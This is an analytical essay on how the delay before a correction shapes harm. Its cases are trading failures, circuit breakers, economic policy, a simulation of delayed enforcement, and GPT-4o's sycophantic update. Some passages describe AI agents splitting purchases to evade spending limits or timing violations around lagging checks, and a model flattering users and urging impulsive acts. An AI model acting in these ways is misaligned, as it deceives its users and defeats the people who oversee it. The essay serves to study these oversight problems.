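**Harm done before the first correction.** A harm that starts at x₀ grows to x₀·e^(aτ) by the time a correction takes effect. If x measures a rate of loss, such as dollars per minute, the total loss by then is x₀·(e^(aτ) − 1)/a. These quantities should be compared with the corrective capacity and with the damage that people can repair or bear.

Of the three tests, only this one matters for a single irreversible harm. Stability describes whether the harm eventually returns to zero, and a loop can be stable even if somebody dies or a secret becomes public during the first delay. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) similarly argues that emergency off switches and rollbacks, which reverse what a system has done, may not work against agents that take consequential and irreversible actions. An unstable loop may be tolerable if each swing does little harm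 and someone has time to redesign the response.

If the harm's growth rate multiplied by the loop delay (aτ) is above 1, a correction that responds only to the latest observation cannot hold the harm. A correction that uses prediction can, but it needs good estimates of both the growth rate and the delay, and errors grow by a factor of at least e^(aτ). Rules of thumb recommend keeping aτ between about 0.1 and 0.5 for a comfortable margin. A loop delay of one doubling time gives an aτ of 0.69, which is workable in theory but leaves little margin for error.

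**Gain times loop delay (kτ).** If a harm does not grow by itself, the correction starts to overshoot when kτ exceeds 0.37, and the swings get larger over time when it exceeds 1.57. For a growing harm, these limits also depend on aτ. Few people outside engineering record the gain, so the evidence will usually be indirect, either a response that continues after the harm has gone or one that swings between too much and too little. If the loop delay causes the swings, each full swing should last roughly four loop delays or more. An agency that takes a year to act might need four years or longer to go from too strict to too lax and back.

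## Stock exchanges and trading programs that fail in minutes

Financial markets dealt with machine-speed failures earlier than most industries. By 2010, computer programs did much of the trading on US stock exchanges. The fastest programs belonged to *high-frequency traders*, firms that buy and resell within fractions of a second. Exchanges time-stamp every trade, so investigators can reconstruct a failure almost second by second and measure how long each part of the correction took.

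### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices, already down more than 4% from the previous day's close, fell another 5% to 6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. The two main US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated together and reported their findings in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. A blog post, Can Turtles Fly's *Flash Crash report released* (2010), reprints the executive summary.

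The trouble began in the E-Mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Investors had been worrying about Greek debt all day, and by 2:30 p.m. the buy orders waiting in the E-Mini had shrunk from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion. At 2:32 a mutual fund company, which officials identified as Waddell & Reed, started to sell 75,000 contracts worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The sale took 20 minutes, whereas the company had needed more than five hours for an earlier sale of the same size in which people entered some of the orders by hand.

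High-frequency traders probably bought many of the first contracts, but they seldom hold much for long. From 2:41 through 2:44, they sold about 2,000 contracts to reduce their holdings, while trading nearly 140,000. The fund's program set its pace by trading volume, so it sold faster as the market got busier, even though buyers had arguably not yet absorbed its earlier sales. The E-Mini fell about 3% in those four minutes. Other firms bought the cheap futures and sold shares against them, which spread the fall to the stock market.

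From 2:45:13 to 2:45:27, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts, mostly passing them back and forth, and bought only about 200 more than they sold. Waiting buy orders dropped to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the price lost another 1.7%. Then, according to CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, sales of 1,100 contracts pushed the price down 12.75 points in about half a second. The gap between the best buying and selling prices widened from a quarter of a point to 6.5 points. This triggered Stop Logic, a pre-set halt that paused trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed at 2:45:33, and the E-Mini then gained more than 40 points, or nearly 4%.

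The fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and kept selling until about 2:51. It sold more than half of its order after 2:45, much of it into a rising market. The halt therefore worked without anyone stopping the program or even knowing about it. The regulators' staff published their full explanation on 30 September, almost five months later.

The fall had been accelerating, from an average of 0.75% a minute between 2:41 and the end of 2:44 to 6.8% a minute in the 15 seconds before the halt. Two measurements can't establish that the acceleration was exponential, but if it was, the pace doubled about every 45 seconds. This suggests that a corrector who responded only to the latest prices would have needed a loop delay of about a minute or less.

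The halt covered only futures. In the stock market, many firms that usually stand ready to buy and sell had programmed their systems to pause after a large price move so that staff could assess it. At about 2:45 many of these systems paused. Staff then had to work out whether the prices were data errors, how much the firm stood to lose, and whether its computers could handle the volume. Some feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. A significant number of firms withdrew completely, and those that switched to manual trading could cover only some of their usual stocks because volume had risen almost tenfold.

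With so few buyers left, some orders to sell at any price were filled at *stub quotes*, placeholder prices that firms post to satisfy a duty to quote and don't expect anyone to use. These were as low as a penny or as high as $100,000. Procter & Gamble shares fell about 36% at one point, according to SEC figures. Another stock opened and closed above $40 but traded at a penny in between.

| Time | Correction | Automatic or human | Result |
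|---|---|---|---|
| 2:45:28 | Exchange pauses E-Mini trading for five seconds | Automatic | Futures stop falling and recover |
| About 2:45 | Trading firms' own systems pause | Automatic | Buyers disappear from many stocks |
| 2:45 to about 3:00 | Staff check data and risks, then resume trading | Human | Most prices return to normal |
| After the close | Exchanges cancel trades at extreme prices | Human | The worst trades no longer count |

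The exchange's halt stopped everyone trading the E-Mini at the same moment. When a firm halted on its own, it protected itself but withdrew its bids from the rest of the market. CME Group (2010) responded to the official report by urging regulators to require uniform price limits and similar brief pauses in the "highly fragmented" stock markets. CME had an obvious interest in praising its own mechanism, but the sequence of events supports its argument.

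The cancellations covered trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 at prices at least 60% away from their earlier level, so a customer who had sold at 55% below the earlier price bore the loss. Bloomberg Law's *Clearly Erroneous Trades, Circuit Breakers, and Related Developments* reports that 20,761 trades in 326 securities were cancelled. The prospect of cancellations may also have deepened the crash, since firms told investigators they had worried that an exchange would cancel one side of their trading and leave them exposed on the other. The SEC approved new cancellation rules that September (Federal Register, 2010).

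### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, software failed at Knight Capital, a broker in New Jersey, and no exchange-wide halt stopped it. Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied, reconstructs what happened.

Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones to send to exchanges. It still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had relied on a counter to stop sending orders once the customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a trading program that the New York Stock Exchange was about to launch, and reused the software switch that had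 once turned Power Peg on. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of eight servers, and Knight had no one check the work.

When the market opened at 9:30 a.m., seven servers worked correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg without its counter, so it kept sending orders for shares that customers had already received. The router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Getting out of these positions cost it over $460 million.

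Knight's staff could have prevented the whole failure. Starting at 8:01 a.m., other orders passing through the router triggered automatic emails reporting the error "Power Peg disabled", and a group of employees received 97 of them before the market opened. Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and its staff generally didn't read them.

When the market opened, senior staff saw an unusually large position building up in an account for trades that Knight's systems could not match to a customer's order. They soon knew something was wrong but not what. The account mixed positions from several sources, and the monitoring screen gave no alarms, did not display the limits and fell behind when volume was high. The router kept sending orders while staff looked for the cause.

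Knight tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Those servers still contained Power Peg, so they began to malfunction in the same way as the eighth. The correction went in the wrong direction rather than too far, and making it sooner would only have done more damage. Disconnecting the router would have required no diagnosis, but Knight had no clear guidance on when technicians should disconnect a faulty system.

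Knight had also set a $2 million limit on the account where the positions were accumulating, but had not connected it to anything that could block orders. The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million per second, so a connected limit could have stopped the router after about a second. Knight already had such a halt for some strategies of another trading group. It also had an automatic price control on orders passing through the router, but this blocked only orders priced more than 9.5% away from the market and did not apply to the 212 orders because they had arrived before the opening.

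The loss drove Knight to "the edge of bankruptcy" (Los Angeles Times, *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine*, 2013), and the firm merged with a rival, GETCO, the following July. More than 14 months after the event, the SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million. These consequences came too late to reduce the damage on the day and could only make Knight and other firms more careful afterwards.

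Knight's history is a reason to doubt that such lessons spread far. In October 2011 one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to generate prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system responsible and added an item to a checklist, but did not consider whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders. Ten months later, a different Knight system sent erroneous orders.

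Narayanan and Kapoor argue that poorly controlled AI makes no business sense, and poor control did ruin Knight's business. But a firm acts on that incentive only if its managers know that control is poor. When Knight's chief executive signed a certification in March 2012 under an SEC rule requiring automatic limits on orders, he and eight senior employees believed that the firm complied. The SEC had adopted the rule in November 2010, so regulators had foreseen this type of failure and required the right kind of protection. The rule didn't help because Knight wasn't following it, and Knight was penalized only after the loss.

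### Price jumps too short for people

People had time to act in both of these failures, even if they used it badly. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012) looked for events that leave no time to act. Their paper, *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, was revised in 2013 as *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*. They searched US share prices from 2006 to 2011 for cases in which a price moved at least ten times in a row in the same direction and changed by more than 0.8%, all in under 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520, or about a dozen per trading day, including a crash that lasted 25 milliseconds.

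Even a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to notice that the king is in checkmate, and in many activities people need at least about a second to notice a signal and physically react. Johnson and colleagues found that the pattern of crashes and upward spikes changes near these times. The sizes of events longer than a second follow a *power law*, in which each doubling in size makes an event rarer by the same factor, as is usual for price movements over longer periods. The pattern broke down when they included crashes shorter than about 650 milliseconds or spikes shorter than about 950. They concluded that only machines take part in the market below these durations.

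Their explanation is a model in which N traders, human or machine, each look at the last m price movements and follow whichever of their strategies has worked best recently. There are 2^(m+1) distinct strategies. With people in the market, strategies outnumber traders, and few traders do the same thing at once. Very fast programs have to be simple, which makes m small, so many of them use the same strategy and trade together. The typical price swing then grows in proportion to N instead of its square root. Doubling the number of traders doubles the swing, compared with an increase of about 41% in the uncrowded market.

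The remedy in this model is therefore to diversify the traders' strategies. Adding traders with randomly chosen strategies shrinks the jumps by a factor of at most 1.4, but adding traders who tend to do the opposite of the crowd shrinks them about tenfold. The X-29 carried backup channels of a different design for a similar reason.

Other researchers doubt that interaction between machines causes most of the jumps. Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, examined the four most volatile months of 2006 to 2011 and blamed market rules. US rules protected only the best price on each exchange, and intermarket sweep orders let a trader run through one exchange's waiting orders without first checking for better prices elsewhere. *Impact and Recovery Process of Mini Flash Crashes* (2017) attributes most of the jumps mainly to a single large order in each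 case. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, compared several years of US data and found that *liquidity*, the supply of waiting orders to trade against, plays the dominant role.

Johnson and colleagues had argued that upward and downward jumps are about equally common, which suggests that the cause isn't a rule aimed only at falling prices. This doesn't rule out Golub and colleagues' explanation, because a sweep order can push a price either way. They left room for other explanations and noted that settling the matter might require data on who made each trade. On the evidence so far, a large order meeting a thin supply of waiting orders seems to explain most of the jumps better than the crowding model, which remains plausible for some.

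The dispute affects which rule a regulator should change, but not whether people can intervene. A jump that lasts 25 milliseconds is over before anyone can see it, whatever caused it. Even trading programs sometimes work with outdated information. *To slow, or not to slow?* (2017) shows that trades in one stock, made one after another on different exchanges, reached the market-wide price report in batches after varying delays.

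### What happens when exchanges halt trading

The five-second halt of 2010 gave buyers time to return. *Introduction to the CME Globex Velocity Logic*, a guide from the software vendor CQG, describes another halt that CME added later. While the exchange holds trading in related options for a few seconds, customers can still enter, change and cancel orders, so prices can re-form before trading resumes.

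Halts that cover the whole stock market last longer. Under the current US rules, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 from the previous close stops trading for 15 minutes. A fall of 13% stops it again, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day. As the COVID-19 pandemic spread, the first threshold halted trading on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020. Trading resumed in an orderly way each time, and the index never reached the second threshold, though it ended 16 March down 12%. Investors had good reason to think that companies were worth less, and a pause could not change that. No one can observe how far prices would have fallen without the halts, so March 2020 is better evidence that halts are workable than that they reduce losses.

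After the flash crash, regulators also introduced halts for individual stocks. The current version, called Limit Up/Limit Down, sets a band around a stock's recent average price and pauses trading for five minutes if the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds. On 24 August 2015, when there was heavy selling in the morning, it halted trading 1,529 times, according to an exchange executive quoted in Markets Media's *Exchanges Plan 'Clearly Erroneous' Revamp* (2016). Many of these halts were in exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares. Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds by buying one and selling the other, but they could not do this reliably while some of those shares had no current price. Some funds fell much further than the shares they held.

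In 2010 individual stocks needed more coordinated trading halts, but five years later the halts themselves disrupted trading. This resembles an overcorrection, although one morning is not enough to establish it. In response, exchanges planned further changes to their rules for cancelling trades, hoping traders would be more willing to return after a halt.

In January 2016 China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall in the CSI 300 index and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The index reached both thresholds on 4 January, the breaker's first day. On 7 January it fell 5% within 15 minutes of the opening, and its loss reached 7% within minutes of trading resuming. Regulators withdrew the breaker that evening, after four trading days.

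The two thresholds were so close together that anyone who still wanted to sell after the first pause had a reason to hurry. Economists call this the *magnet effect*. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam's 1994 model showed that traders who fear a halt may sell earlier, making the halt more likely. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, a later paper by Hui Chen and colleagues, presents a model in which a breaker can make prices more volatile and raise the chance of reaching its own threshold. The effect is hard to measure in real markets because prices near a threshold are usually falling for other reasons too. Chinese shares were under pressure that week from a weakening currency and the expected end of a ban on sales by large shareholders. Still, the second fall on 7 January was fast, as the models predict.

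### Which of these conditions hold for AI

Exchanges have unusual advantages in containing fast failures. Everyone can see prices at once, and a wrong price is most of the harm, so a program can detect trouble by watching a single number. The exchange can stop all trading in the contracts it runs, and its members have agreed to rules that allow it to cancel trades. Pausing is also fairly safe, because traders keep what they own during a five-second pause, whereas the X-29 aircraft's computers could not have paused for even one second.

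A company that runs an AI model on its own computers can record what the model does, but it has no signal like a market price that moves when an action is harmful. Simple counts would still reveal some failures. The SEC pointed out that Knight could have compared the orders leaving its router with those entering it. A similar check could stop an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) if it turned one request into thousands of purchases, but would miss an agent that sent a single confidential file to the wrong person.

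The company can also cut off a customer or withdraw the model from everyone. It loses this power if it publishes the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, because other people can then run copies on their own machines. When agents from many companies deal with each other, the situation is closer to the stock market in 2010, where each firm could halt only its own systems. Proposals to halt AI development face a similar problem, because it has no central operator.

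Cancellation works for some of what AI agents do. A shop can refund a purchase, and an engineer can restore a deleted file from a backup. But nobody can make a secret confidential again once other people have read it. Actions like that have to be stopped beforehand, by limiting what the system may do without permission. The SEC's rule for brokers similarly requires them to block an erroneous order before it reaches the market.

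Pausing an AI service may also cause harm. If a hospital depends on a model to sort urgent cases, switching it off could endanger patients unless staff can take over, and some of the trading firms that went back to manual work in 2010 could not keep up. The threshold for a pause also needs care, because traders hurry when they see a halt coming, and an agent that knew its spending limit might split a large purchase into several small ones to finish its task. A limit on the total across all of an agent's actions would be harder to get around. The SEC's rule similarly requires limits on a broker's combined exposure as well as checks on single orders.

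## Economic policy and simulated agents under a slow regulator

Traders who sell early because they expect a trading halt are reacting to the expected correction as well as to the market. Governments face the same behaviour at a slower pace when they try to smooth out booms and recessions. They act months late, and people watch what they do and plan around it. Economists have studied both the delay and the anticipation for decades, and a 2026 simulation combines them.

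### Stabilisation policies that cause cycles

The economist A. W. Phillips, who had trained as an engineer, applied control theory to economic policy in articles published in 1954 and 1957. In his models, a government observes how far output is from its target and adjusts its spending. It can do this in three ways, which engineers call proportional, integral and derivative control.

A proportional policy sets the stimulus according to the current shortfall. Suppose private spending falls permanently by $100 million a month, and the government adds one dollar for every dollar of shortfall. Leaving aside knock-on effects, output settles $50 million a month below target, because any smaller shortfall would bring a smaller stimulus. An integral policy keeps raising the stimulus while a shortfall remains, so it can close the gap completely. But by the time reports show that the gap has closed,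 increases ordered earlier have pushed output past the target. A derivative policy responds to how fast output is changing, so it eases off during a recovery, which damps the swings.

Phillips found that well-meant policies could cause cycles when they took effect with a lag. The 1957 article examined how the result depends on the shape of the lag, for instance whether a policy takes effect all at once after a delay or gradually.

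With a single fixed lag, the integral policy follows the basic delay equation for a harm that does not grow by itself. If the government raises the stimulus each quarter by half the reported gap, the gain k is 0.5 per quarter. With a loop delay τ of two quarters, kτ is 1, so output overshoots and then settles. With a delay of four quarters, kτ is 2, above the limit of 1.57, so each swing is larger than the last.

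### Where the delay comes from

Friedman (1948), in *A Monetary and Fiscal Framework for Economic Stability*, divided the delay into three lags. The first runs from the need for action to the recognition of that need, which is the detection delay. The second runs from recognition to action, and the third from action to its effects. The second lag includes the decision delay and some of the action delay, because officials who have chosen a new tax rate still have to print forms and inform taxpayers.

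A policy that can start quickly may still take a long time to work. A central bank can buy bonds almost at once, but the purchases affect employment indirectly, through interest rates and people's holdings of money. Public works take much longer to organise, but they employ people as soon as they begin. Friedman had no reliable measurements of the third lag, between action and effect, and called much of this analysis conjectural.

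Friedman preferred to rely on automatic changes in the government's budget. In a recession, tax receipts fall and payments to the unemployed rise without anyone having to recognise it. Like a pre-set halt, this needs no decision during the event, but the size of the response still depends on the size of the problem. The third lag remains, however, and if it were long and variable enough, even an automatic stimulus might often take effect after the recovery had begun. Friedman could not rule this out, but he expected discretionary policy to do more harm in such conditions, since its total lag would usually be longer.

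### How good the timing has to be

In an essay of 1953, reprinted in 1966, *The effects of a full-employment policy on economic stability*, Friedman turned the argument into a formula. Let x be the amount by which national income would differ from its normal level without the policy, and y the amount that the policy adds. Actual income then differs from normal by x + y. The variance, which is the average squared deviation from the mean, is

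σ² = σx² + σy² + 2r·σx·σy

σx is the typical size of the original fluctuations and σy the typical size of the policy's effects. The correlation r measures the timing. It is −1 if the policy always pushes in exact proportion against the fluctuation, and 0 if the two are unrelated. The policy reduces the variance only if the last two terms add up to less than zero, which requires

r < −σy/(2σx)

A policy as large as the fluctuations therefore reduces them only if its correlation with them is below −0.5, so pushing in the right direction slightly more often than in the wrong one is not enough.

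The formula also gives the best size for a policy with imperfect timing. The variance is smallest when σy = −r·σx, which leaves 1 − r² of the original variance. At r = −0.7, the best policy is 70% as large as the fluctuations and leaves 51% of the variance. The typical deviation, which is the square root of the variance, shrinks by only 29%. With the same r, a policy more than 1.4 times as large as the fluctuations would increase the variance.

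To see how r depends on delay, suppose income would rise and fall in a regular five-year cycle without the policy, and the policy is an exact mirror image of this cycle but arrives late. Then r = −cos(2πτ/P), where τ is the loop delay and P is the cycle length.

| Loop delay | Correlation r | Best size of policy, relative to the fluctuations | Variance left at the best size | Variance left by a full-sized policy |
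|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 months | −0.9 | 90% | 19% | 20% |
| 7.6 months | −0.7 | 70% | 51% | 60% |
| 10 months | −0.5 | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| 12.1 months | −0.3 | 30% | 91% | 140% |
| 15 months | 0 | none | 100% | 200% |

A full-sized policy that acts ten months late leaves the variance unchanged. At fifteen months it doubles the variance, and over a range of longer delays it mostly stimulates booms and deepens recessions.

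The formula is arithmetic, so the dispute is about the value of r. Nobody can observe r, because nobody sees what income would have been without the policy. Economists instead estimate it from a model or simulate a different policy over the same years. *The Importance of Stable Money* (Bordo and Schwartz, 1983) reviews simulations in which the money supply grows at a fixed rate whatever happens to the economy. Friedman found that such a rule would have done better than US policy between the world wars. For the period from the Second World War to the mid-1960s, most studies found that officials using their judgment did better than a rule of 3% or 4% growth. For nine industrial countries from the late 1960s to the late 1970s, the fixed rule again did better. Bordo and Schwartz favour a fixed rule, but the middle period suggests that officials who act late can sometimes improve on not responding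 at all.

Arthur Okun, an economist at the Brookings Institution, defended active policy in *Fiscal-Monetary Activism* (Okun, 1972). He began with the conditions under which it would work perfectly. Officials would need to foresee demand and the effects of their own actions, pursue no other goal, and have instruments that were powerful, precise and free to adjust. They could then divide the gap by the known effect of each unit of policy and apply that amount. Okun called these conditions the activist's paradise and did not think they held in practice. But he argued that their absence did not justify a fixed policy, and that the question was how large the swings in policy should be. Friedman's formula supports him, because whenever r is below zero, a small enough policy does better than none.

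### When people learn the policy

Friedman's formula takes x as given, as though people behaved the same way whatever the government did. What happened to Phillips's most famous finding shows why this is unsafe. Phillips found that wages in Britain rose faster when unemployment was low, a pattern that seemed to have held for about a century. Governments concluded that they could reduce unemployment by accepting higher inflation. According to Humphrey (1986), the relationship began to break down almost as soon as they tried. Humphrey treats this breakdown as an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical regularity collapses once the authorities try to exploit it.

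According to Bordo and Schwartz, if prices rise faster than workers expected when they agreed their wages, labour becomes cheaper in real terms and firms hire more people. Once workers expect the higher inflation, they demand higher wages and firms cut employment back to its former level, but the inflation remains. In a 1975 model by Thomas Sargent and Neil Wallace, people work out the government's rule for responding to the economy and allow for it in advance, so the rule has no effect on output.

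That model makes the strong assumption that people have no persistent forecasting errors. In the model, adaptation cancels a policy. Adaptation can instead make a late policy cause cycles, if people respond to how strict enforcement is now and enforcers respond to people's earlier behavior.

### A population that watches the regulator

Igor Itkin, an independent researcher, studied this second possibility in *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems*. In the paper's mathematical model, x is the share of a population that breaks the rules, and it changes according to

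x'(t) = x(t)·(1 − x(t))·[a − C·p(x(t−τ))]

Here a is the advantage of breaking the rules, C is the loss from being punished, and p is the probability of punishment, which depends on how common rule-breaking was one loop delay ago. This is the delayed replicator equation from evolutionary game theory, in which a strategy spreads when it does better than the alternative. While rule-breakers are rare and punishment is unlikely, their number grows at a rate close to a.

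The probability p rises along an S-shaped curve, from almost 0 when few people break the rules to almost 1 when most do. A parameter s sets how sharply it rises. (Itkin writes k for this parameter, but it is not the gain.) Rule-breaking stops spreading at the share x* where the expected punishment equals the advantage, so p(x*) = a/C.

Near x*, the growth of rule-breaking and the punishment cancel out. A small deviation u from x* therefore follows the basic delay equation without growth, u'(t) = −b·u(t−τ), with a gain of b = C·x*(1−x*)·p'(x*), where p'(x*) is the slope of the curve at x*. The familiar limit bτ < π/2 gives the critical delay:

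τ = π/(2C·x*(1−x*)·p'(x*))

For example, with C = 2, a = 1, s = 10 and x* = 0.5, the slope is 10 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5, the gain is 2 × 0.25 × 2.5 = 1.25, and the critical delay is about 1.26 time units. Rule-breaking initially doubles about every 0.7 units, so the critical delay is slightly less than two doubling times. Overshoot begins at a much shorter delay of about 0.29 units.

Two ways of being tougher reduce the delay the system can tolerate. Doubling the sharpness to 20 halves the critical delay to 0.63. Doubling the punishment to C = 4, with the S-curve unchanged, lowers the share of rule-breakers at balance from 50% to 39% but also cuts the critical delay to 0.88.

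Itkin proves that, beyond the critical delay, the swings in this model level off at a steady size, which is close to zero just past that point and increases with the delay. In the basic equation, the swings grow for ever.

Itkin then tested the idea on 240 simulated agents in a network of six communities. At each of 500 steps, an agent chooses loyal, moderate or radical behaviour. Radical behaviour earns the most and costs the most if the institution punishes it. The institution averages the agents' activity into an alarm signal, and the chance of punishment depends on what that signal was some number of steps earlier. Itkin compared three kinds of agent:

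- Fixed-policy agents choose at random with constant probabilities (8% for radical behaviour) and ignore the institution.
- Reactive agents follow a simple threshold rule based on the latest alarm they can see, their neighbours and whether they have just been punished. They remember nothing else.
- Learning agents keep a table of how well each action has paid in each of 36 situations, and usually choose the best.

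Itkin ran each combination of agent and delay 50 times and counted a run as "runaway" if the radical share exceeded 40% at some point in the second half. The average share over that half never exceeded 30% in these runs, so "runaway" here refers to large swings rather than unlimited growth or a takeover.

| Delay (steps) | Fixed-policy | Reactive | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 10% |
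| 4 | 0% | 80% | 18% |
| 8 | 0% | 96% | 32% |
| 14 | 0% | 96% | 50% |
| 20 | 0% | 96% | 66% |

The result is clearest for reactive agents, whose runs were all stable without delay. At a delay of two steps, 90% were still stable, but at three steps 62% ran away. When the visible alarm is low, these agents all become more radical. The institution reacts too late to prevent the damage, and its crackdown continues after the agents have backed down.

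The zeros for fixed-policy agents carry little information. Agents who choose radical behaviour 8% of the time will almost never exceed 40% as a group, and punishment has no effect on them, whether it is enforced well or badly.

Itkin concludes that learning protects against delay because the agents' tables keep a record of past punishment. The comparison at long delays supports this, but even without any delay, only about 42% of the learning agents' runs were stable, compared with all of the reactive agents' runs. Memory seems to make agents less sensitive to delay without making them stable.

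Sharper enforcement led to more runaway runs in the simulation too. With learning agents and a delay of 15 steps, the share of runaway runs rose from 16% at a sharpness of 3 to 64% at 40, with half of the increase between 7 and 10. Letting the regulator learn helped only modestly. At a delay of six steps, it reduced runaway runs from 32% to 20%, but runs with smaller oscillations rose from 32% to 40%. With 50 runs in each group, the improvement could be due to chance. The learning regulator still received old information, which may limit how well even a very intelligent regulator can do.

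### What carries over to AI

Itkin recommends gradual enforcement over sharp thresholds, and Friedman's formula likewise implies a smaller response when timing is poor. Both recommendations suit problems that have some natural limit. Friedman's fluctuations reverse by themselves, and rule-breaking in Itkin's model slows as it fills the population. But if a harm keeps growing exponentially, any response with a gain below the growth rate will fail to contain it. A regulator facing a self-spreading program would therefore make a serious mistake if it responded gently because its information was old. Shortening the delay is safer because it helps with both kinds of problem.

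Agents that exploit outdated enforcement are a more direct concern. In an online marketplace where AI agents sell goods, the operator might set the number of spot checks according to last month's complaints. An agent instructed to maximise profit could notice that checks had become rare and start listing doubtful products. If many agents did so together, complaints would rise and checks would increase a month later. By then the misconduct would have stopped, and honest sellers would bear much of the burden of the crackdown. This could happen without the agents communicating or intending to harm the market, because each would be responding to the same drop in checks.

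This cycle depends on a feature of Itkin's model that real institutions can change. The model's institution punishes whoever is radical now, with a probability based on how everyone behaved earlier. An agent that breaks the rules during a quiet period is never punished for it. Courts, by contrast, usually punish a particular party for a particular past act. If the marketplace kept records and fined sellers for what they did last month, sellers could not safely break the rules during a quiet period, even though the fine came late. Such penalties require someone who can still pay and who cares about paying. The program that made the sale may no longer exist, so the fine would have to fall on the company that ran it.

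The numbers do not carry over to real institutions, because Itkin did not fit the model to one and a delay of eight steps does not correspond to any particular number of days. The paper has one author, and its agents cannot plan, communicate or coordinate. The reactive agents follow a single hand-written rule, and 27% of their runs in a denser network ran away even without a delay. Itkin also cites a 2012 study by Ryota Iijima of a class of models in which delay leaves the balance stable, so the effect of delay depends on how agents and institutions respond to each other.

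More capable agents could change the result in either direction. The learners can distinguish only 36 situations, which give them no way to represent the twenty-step delay in punishment. An AI agent that discovered the delay could time its violations around it, and might do more damage than the reactive agents did. But it could also foresee the crackdown and stop early, which would damp the swings. Testing this would require running current AI agents under a delayed regulator and varying what they know about the delay.

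## Chatbots and image generators corrected by users, press and regulators

Two consumer products test the market claim directly. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of its chatbot ChatGPT that flattered people, and withdrew it within days. The following winter, Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X, produced sexualised images of real people on a huge scale until the company restricted it. In each case, one correction stopped or reduced the behaviour, and a separate, much slower one was meant to punish the company or compensate the people harmed.

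### GPT-4o's flattering update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard AI model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was *sycophantic*, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as endorsing harmful statements.

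Users complained and posted examples online. OpenAI monitored usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving. Late that night, staff removed much of the problem by changing the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable.

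The loop delay was therefore about three and a half days for the partial correction and five for the full one. Detection took most of that time. The decision took hours, and the action was easy because OpenAI still had the old version and ran the model on computers it controlled.

OpenAI could have avoided even this delay. Before a release, it runs automatic tests on fixed sets of questions, has experts talk to the model, checks for safety problems and gives the new version to a small number of users, whose reactions it compares with those of other users (an *A/B test*). The automatic tests looked good, and the A/B test users seemed to like the model. Some of the experts said that it felt slightly off, but most of their concerns were about tone and style. No test measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI trusted the good results over the experts'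 unease, a decision it later described as "the wrong call."

User approval had also helped cause the problem. During reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

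A thumbs-up measures approval rather than the harm that corrective feedback has to measure. If people approve of a harmful behaviour, responding to their ratings reinforces it. The gain k in the delay equation is then negative, so the harm grows even if it would not have grown by itself, and a shorter delay makes it grow faster. With a gain of −0.1 per day, the harm doubles about every 11 days if the loop delay is a week, and about every 7 days if there is no delay.

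The A/B test could not catch this because it relied on the same kind of evidence as the new reward signal, so both had the same flaw, like Stein's identical flight computers. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B results look good.

### The model that customers wanted back

The rollback removed the April update but left GPT-4o in place. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released its successor, GPT-5, and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice. Many customers protested. Some had built their work around the old model, and others missed its warmth or described it as a friend. Within about a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring it back for paying customers, and within a week it had returned. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after two weeks' notice. The company said that only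 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day.

OpenAI responded to customer feedback even faster in August than in April, but this time by restoring GPT-4o, a model that people would soon blame for deaths. On 26 August the parents of a sixteen-year-old who had confided in ChatGPT sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Their son had died by suicide in April, two weeks before the flattering update, so the rollback could not have helped him. The parents said OpenAI had designed the ordinary GPT-4o to foster dependence. OpenAI denied responsibility and argued that their son had misused the product. Seven more suits followed in California in November, four of them over suicides. The plaintiffs alleged that OpenAI had rushed GPT-4o out despite internal warnings that it was too sycophantic.

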